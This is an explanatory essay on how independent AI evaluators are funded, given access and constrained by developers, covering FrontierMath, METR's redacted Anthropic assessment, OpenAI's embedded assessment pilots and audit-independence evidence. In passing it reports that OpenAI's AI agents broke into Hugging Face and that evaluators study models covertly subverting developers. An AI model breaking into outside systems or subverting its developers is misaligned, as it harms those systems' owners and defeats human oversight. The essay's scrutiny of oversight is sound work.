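Only the last row has a gap in the direction that cheating would produce. With scores near 50%, a gap between sets of 237 and 53 problems has to exceed about 15 points to be statistically significant, so this 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest advantage.

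In Tier 4 the models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI correctly concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results showed "no evidence of over-fitting". If the two sets of problems were equally hard, the probability of a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would be about 3%, and about 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro's, according to an exact test, which is more reliable than the formula above for such small sets. But the held-back problems seem to be easier for these models, so the comparison could hide a real advantage on the other 28.

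In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after an audit found mistakes in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. A model that had memorised the old answers would have lost marks when the wrong ones were corrected. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed similar. This evidence is indirect, since some of the mistakes may have been in the questions rather than the answers, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's models had memorised the answers.

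Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version at its launch, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic had no access to the problems, so a company evidently didn't need OpenAI's privileges to do well. Those privileges may still have saved OpenAI time in 2025, when scores were low and each gain attracted attention.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is 40 of the 41 unpublished problems that remained. Leaked answers can't explain that result, because the model missed only one problem in total, and so at most one of those OpenAI had never seen. But because a model has now solved nearly all of Tier 4, the test can no longer separate good models from better ones.

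OpenAI still decided how to present the comparison with its rivals. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the announcement first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on Tier 4, then 78%, and a day later 83%. OpenAI said that it was correcting figures to reflect each model's best available performance, and that most scores vary by a few points between runs. This explanation is possible, since a ten-point difference on this tier is only four problems, but the second version made Astra's lead look twice as large as it had in the first.

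### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It has largely done this for FrontierMath. The benchmark's pages now name OpenAI as a funder with exclusive access, and the announcement of GPT-5.4's results gives exact counts of the problems and solutions OpenAI holds. Epoch AI also commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, although its list of clients may leave out work worth less than $30,000.

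Some of the money for mathematics benchmarks now comes from funders other than OpenAI. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of a new collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems. OpenAI remains a client, and it paid for the 2026 audit. This gave it a part in correcting problems it owned, but Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement.

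The new collection avoids the original difficulty because no mathematician has solved its problems. Epoch AI therefore has no answers to leak, only programs that check whether a proposed solution works. OpenAI paid for work on these programs too, but this time Epoch AI offers access on its *FrontierMath* page to any organisation that pays the fee, and promises to give nobody exclusive rights.

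## Evaluators that take no company payment but need company access

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on that developer for the evidence it examines. METR charges AI companies nothing, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR published its assessment of the company in November 2026. METR was free to tell readers about the removals, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had reached a warning threshold. Refusing fees seems to have left METR able to criticise Anthropic, but often unable to show the evidence behind its criticism.

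Epoch AI could in principle have found another sponsor for FrontierMath, but METR can't go elsewhere for access to Anthropic's internal records.

### METR's unpaid work

Most of METR's income comes from donations. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR was once open to gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, provided that the donors weren't senior decision-makers and that the gifts stayed below half of its funding.

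METR's free tokens weaken its claim to take nothing from companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that tokens are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges thinks METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, but says it never would. If other donors gave it more, METR could buy tokens at market price, but it couldn't buy access to Anthropic's offices.

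METR used to make modest claims about its work there. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it denied having audited anyone and said it had not meant to claim to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Developers have since described a more ambitious role. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "employee-like access" to outside evaluators such as METR, who would verify that the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

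Gyges objected that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. Gyges also doubted that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees. Both points are sound, and METR's earlier statement suggests it would once have agreed. But they leave open how much an evaluator without legal powers can still uncover.

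### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Gyges wrote. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of that speedup was due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks in total. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

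*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released and learned when most of Anthropic's staff could first use them. Someone who followed only product launches would miss those models. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

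METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks where it is clear what counts as success. The team was not unanimous, and METR called the estimate highly uncertain, saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method.

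| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how task difficulty varies. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure with all developers included could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

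Anthropic's staff were far more impressed. Their average estimate in informal polls was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence, rather than leading with it for an alarming headline, because people who write code faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

In October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced closer access for METR, with six METR employees now in its offices using company equipment. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic must have meant operational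 dependence in a narrower sense than the everyday one, because it supplies the desks, laptops and data these METR employees use.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. At the top of the page, METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Further down, METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

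Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason, adding that the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a better excuse than companies usually have. METR was studying how a developer speeds up AI research, so a full account of its evidence might have shown others how to do the same. Anyone who worries about the pace of AI has some reason to want those details withheld. However, the same excuse would cover almost any internal record about research, including one that made Anthropic look careless. METR had seen the originals, so it could tell whether the details were harmful or just embarrassing.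 It recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR's right to disclose the redactions matters because readers would otherwise have seen a confident estimate with little support and might have blamed METR. Even with the disclosure, another evaluator could check METR's reading of the missing evidence only with Anthropic's permission.

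Many people accepted the finding anyway. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) listed the redactions among the assessment's limitations but still thought the central finding was significant. Scripps News (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". Most readers had to rely on METR's reputation instead of the evidence.

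The estimate is weak evidence that METR will publish what a company would rather hide, because it probably did not embarrass Anthropic much. In September, Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. METR's figure supported his argument. Investors also may not have minded learning, in the month Anthropic went public, that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

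### Where METR contradicted Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a harder test. Anthropic publishes these reports to argue that its models are safe enough, so a negative review hurts the company.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with AI research done by AI, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model, and METR thought the results gave little information about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It added that it had found in earlier research that people judge such things badly.

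METR examined the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

The dispute was over whether AI had doubled the pace of research. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the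 company's main indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence accurately reported its best guess. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and estimates of this kind are uncertain by a third or more in either direction. The public version left out that doubt, which the private version had conveyed. Only someone with access to both could have noticed the difference, so this is the best evidence so far that an unpaid evaluator inside a company can reveal something useful. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the private wording as non-public information, but evidently allowed it to be published.

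Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed its own threshold, so METR's disagreement did not have to change much. METR also published its view 16 weeks after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was moving at twice its former pace, it would have made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

Gyges had argued that METR's staff knew Anthropic could throw them out "if they don't play nice". METR criticised the February report in May, and by August it was working inside the company with more access than it had expected, so one published criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. METR may have phrased other criticisms more gently, or Anthropic may have seen an advantage in tolerating a polite critic. Outsiders can't rule out either.

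### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside a developer with agreed access to its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

Some of the terms come from the evaluators' announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Others come from passages the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). An agreement may include a term even where the table shows a dash.

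| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Research organisation | Company | US nonprofit | US 501(c)(3) |
| Payment | – | – | Accepts no funding from AI companies; uses free tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Length | Four months | – | – | Six weeks |
| Staff approval | – | – | – | OpenAI must approve each person |
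| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Internal workings of models | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
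| Appeal | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Goodfire differs from the other three groups. OpenAI said that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it probably shouldn't be counted as an outside check on OpenAI.

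METR can set its own priorities, but only within one reinforcement learning run that OpenAI selected. Reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for good results, is a sensible place to look for unwanted behavior, but METR would not see problems in other runs. There is only a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well.

Transluce published the most detail. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, since each refusal will be made public. OpenAI can screen the proposed staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle trade secrets, but it could also use the screening to keep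 out a known critic.

The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. A developer may use a model internally for months before release, and dangers can arise during that time. Transluce may test at least one such model but may not publish the results. Instead, it will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Bovens's terms, that committee is the forum, because it can question OpenAI's managers. The public has to trust the committee to do so, even though nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares.

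Apollo Research accepted a different limit. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a team skipped a safety test, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can't report the claim. It can tell readers that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken claims, but it also lets the company block evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

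OpenAI had set out its general principles for outside assessors two months earlier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often allow companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding about poor management.

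GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, had proposed a tougher version in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. Transluce has such a route, but its pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

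### Sam Altman's promise and the dismissed researchers

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI was under pressure because its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that summer and Anthropic had just promised to give evaluators access.

The agreements fall well short of that vow, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx also said that none could read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to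 involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo Research had argued for more access in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that outsiders usually test a finished model shortly before release, which is too late to catch problems that arise during development or internal use. Its main example was the Hugging Face break-in, and it concluded that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

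Apollo then agreed to a pilot with OpenAI on terms that it said did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI understood the job to cover only "one part of one model's training".

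OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models.

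Starting with a small pilot is reasonable when nobody has much experience of running one. But the lack of an agreed standard doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September, and GovAI and Apollo had both published proposals before OpenAI settled its terms. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a separate pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

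The dispute also involves three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn. Afterwards they said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

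OpenAI's statement to NPR suggests otherwise, since it describes the pilots as a beginning. NPR does not report that OpenAI dismissed the three because of their views on evaluators, and the timing alone can't establish that. A dismissed employee may judge a former employer harshly, but Korbak's claim about access doesn't depend on his motives, because Transluce and Apollo say much the same about their own terms. The dismissals could also make remaining employees hesitate to approach an evaluator who must report the contact to OpenAI.

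Apollo's behaviour complicates the arguments of both critics and defenders of these evaluators. It complained publicly about OpenAI during the pilot, which an evaluator afraid of losing access would be unlikely to do. But it also let OpenAI list it as an embedded assessor on terms it considered inadequate, and more people will probably see the list than the complaint.

### What Transluce would lose without developers' employees

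Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but 38% of its 2025 revenue came from people who worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. The table shows what would have happened if those gifts had stopped and nothing had replaced them. The last column assumes that Transluce spent all its money evenly over the year.

| Gifts lost | Share of 2025 revenue | Increase needed from all other sources | Equivalent running time |
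|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 6% | 6% | About three weeks |
| Anthropic employees | 32% | 47% | Nearly four months |
| Both | 38% | 61% | Four and a half months |

Transluce could probably make up for losing the OpenAI employees' gifts by delaying one hire. If Anthropic's employees stopped giving, it would have to cut staff or persuade its other supporters to give almost 50% more, unless it had savings.

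The money therefore gives Transluce little reason to go easy on OpenAI, especially since its largest known group of donors works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A harsh report on OpenAI would put 6% of Transluce's revenue at risk, compared with 32% for a harsh report on Anthropic, so the conflict of interest would be most acute if Transluce compared the two companies. Transluce partly anticipates this with a policy of disclosing, whenever it publishes findings about a system, any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

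Treating Anthropic's employees as a single donor to Transluce may overstate their power. If fifty employees gave, some might give more after a critical report, because they had donated in the hope of stricter oversight. But if two gave most of the money, either could cause a crisis by ceasing to donate. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from each company's employees but not the number of donors, which would help outsiders judge the risk.

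METR avoids this problem by refusing such gifts, but the amount of money it forgoes is about to grow. Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars in shares to charity, and METR will not accept any of it directly. It could still receive some indirectly, because it accepts grants from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, where the fund's staff rather than individual donors choose the recipients. METR's rule covers gifts that employees make or direct, so an employee could apparently give to such a fund without breaking the rule, provided they did not name METR.

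### Shared donors and former colleagues

Joe Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the study of industry influence on technology research, thinks that rules about direct payments miss most of the problem. In late November 2026 he mapped the connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety. He repeatedly found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities help set up evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

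One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley has worked for OpenAI, for a Georgetown University research centre funded by effective altruists, and for Longview Philanthropy.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying the inspectors of BP and Shell. Few people would call those inspectors independent. He then asks, as METR's own conflict of interest policy does, whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of staff conflicts.

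Gyges had already supplied some details of that kind. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts company staff. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, once supported the organisation METR split off from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

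In response, some people involved in the Forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for independence. Bak-Coleman's second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), called the standard's loopholes glaring. Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems, and counts the interests of spouses and dependants. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict that it can't remove. These rules deal with the finances of individual staff but do much less about friendships or donors who support the whole organisation.

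Evaluators also have a practical reason to hire people with ties to AI companies. Expertise is scarce, which is also why financial regulators hire from Wall Street. METR competes with the companies for the same researchers. If it had excluded everyone with former colleagues at Anthropic, it might not have found anyone who could spot what was wrong with Anthropic's survey.

Bak-Coleman expected to hear that particular donors had given up their stakes or particular employees had sold their shares. He replied in advance that his argument concerns the structure, not anyone's intentions, and that public trust matters as well as the reality. He is right about trust, because an evaluator whose backers hold shares in the company will struggle to convince a sceptic, however good its work is. But his map shows connections, not their effects, as does the count of computing professors who had ever taken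 money from a technology company. METR has as many ties to Anthropic as any evaluator he could have picked, yet it publicly said that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion.

Shared donors and careers may influence what evaluators look for more than what they report. Apollo is studying whether OpenAI's models covertly subvert their developers, METR is looking for misaligned behaviour during training, and Transluce is reviewing tests for deception and manipulation. The donors on Bak-Coleman's map are most concerned about these dangers. But they are also an obvious choice after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to agree to the scope. None of the four evaluators set out to study how ChatGPT affects its users.

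## Which rules would make funded evaluators independent?

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from a field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Researchers and the state's pollution regulator stopped some factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and had inspectors repeat a sample of the measurements. Under these rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. AI evaluators mostly rely on weaker rules, such as disclosing conflicts of interest. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028, but the developers will still choose and pay the auditors.

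A developer can influence an evaluator through money, ownership of the work, access, publication rights, and ties to the evaluator's staff or donors. Disclosure lets readers see which of these influences are present but doesn't remove any of them. Stronger rules remove some but usually leave at least one.

### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so evaluators wrote their own standard.

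AEF-1 requires that the developer, which it calls the "system provider", "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers these requirements with specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any shares a competitor holds in the evaluator. METR has published its checklist answers alongside its reports.

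The rule on control prevents the crudest use of money by barring a developer from owning the body that checks it. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 adds that evaluators should keep full editorial control, which would stop developers from using publication rights to influence them. Neither document has legal force.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

On 3 December 2026 Bak-Coleman published a detailed critique of the standard. He imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator that their father's charity supports. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. The brother also fears that a harsh report would mean no more invitations, so he writes a favourable one and takes the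 job. None of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

Parts of this deliberately absurd story have real counterparts. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 involved an evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits Tom Cunningham, who had recently left OpenAI for METR, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's risks.

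Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required, but other evaluators might not. Medical and scientific journals ask authors about recent competing interests as well as current ones. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts those from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar rule would let evaluators keep staff who used to work at OpenAI as long as they named them, so the shortage of experts is no argument against it.

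AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar that developer's rivals. Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator that tests OpenAI, as long as the evaluator disclosed Anthropic's shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, nineteen months before OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake, and the announcements contain no information on whether it has any control over Goodfire.

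US heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose drug competes with one in the guideline may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Funding from a rival is easy to overlook because most people worry that evaluators will be too lenient, whereas a rival's money would push them to be too harsh.

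AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but the brother in the story would have nothing to report about his sister or father. It also doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, which is a real gap because some large donors to AI safety work are also investors in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' hope of future access. He is right, but better disclosure wouldn't help much either, since everyone who tests unreleased models has the same hope.

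People who fill in a form tend to answer the questions on it, and adding questions about job offers and siblings to AEF-1's checklist would take almost no work. The Forum has had little time to reply, but it could argue that AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts already covers both. Bak-Coleman also notes that the medical journal editors' conflict policy takes about a page, while AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and cites almost nothing from outside AI. But Cochrane's reviewers complained that journals often fail to enforce medicine's conflict rules.

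### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Even perfect disclosure might not change what an evaluator writes. Most reports of drug trials name the sponsor, and Cochrane still found that sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's product about a quarter more often than other trials did.

Credit ratings show the same pattern. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies themselves and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. People knew that companies paid for their own ratings, so openness about the conflict had not removed it.

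This evidence is indirect. It shows that bias can persist despite disclosure, but not how much worse the bias would be without disclosure. The tobacco companies' secret projects suggest that it could be much worse.

Disclosure is more clearly useful to readers. When METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, readers could see how far they had to take METR's word. But readers who learn that 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic's employees still can't work out how much to discount a favourable report on Anthropic.

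### Fair fees or no fees

Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. In its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, at least until the field has matured enough for other arrangements. It wants evaluation to follow the model of larger, well-established industries. It refuses any payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and any grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company don't work on that company's evaluation.

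The ban on grants is sensible because a developer could use a grant to reward a friendly evaluator. A fee instead pays for a defined piece of work, at a price outsiders could compare with other fees. Fees also make the companies that create the need for testing pay for it, and they make evaluators less dependent on donors, who may also prefer certain results.

Refusing company money, as METR does, prevents influence through direct payment more completely. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would lose free tokens and access but no income. If every evaluator did the same, donors would have to pay for everything, which may be possible for a few evaluators but probably not for yearly audits of every large developer.

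Apollo's ban on payment by results does not solve the harder problem that a dissatisfied client can hire another evaluator the next year. Suppose an evaluator gets all its income from five developers that pay equal fees. Even if none of its contracts mentions results, a harsh report could cost it 20% of its income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), which proposes a different system, gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and it ignored signs of fraud when they appeared.

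### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie, two fellows in AI policy, want developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose the assessors and pay them. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, each of the top companies would pay between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what a large US company pays its financial auditors. One company's contribution could therefore match everything the AI Safety Fund has raised.

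An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different developer after a fixed period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Industry has paid for useful inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers. The association grew into the TÜV organisations that now test cars and medical devices.

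A pool would weaken the link between a harsh report and a lost fee. With five equal contributors, an angry developer could still withdraw a fifth of the money, but the loss would be spread over all the assessors, so each would have little reason to soften its findings. Compulsory contributions would prevent developers from withdrawing at all. The Health Effects Institute has similar protection because the government provides half its money.

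The plan is weakest on who would run the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start it, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and they cite the Meridian Institute's management of that fund as a precedent for independent administration. By the time they published, Meridian had announced its closure and the Forum had taken over the fund's management. If the same thing happened to an assessment fund, the developers' trade association would choose who assesses the developers. A pooled fund also can't compel developers to give assessors access to their systems.

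### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring every plant with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly pollution audit from a firm that the plant hired and paid. Audit teams needed degrees in science or engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

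Regulators, auditors and plant representatives all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator designed a different system and tested it on all 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. They chose 233 plants at random for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules ran for two years from 2009:

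1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing for the business.
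4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for fine dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors mostly reported readings slightly below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention, and seldom claimed that a plant was spotless.

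The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it, and a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
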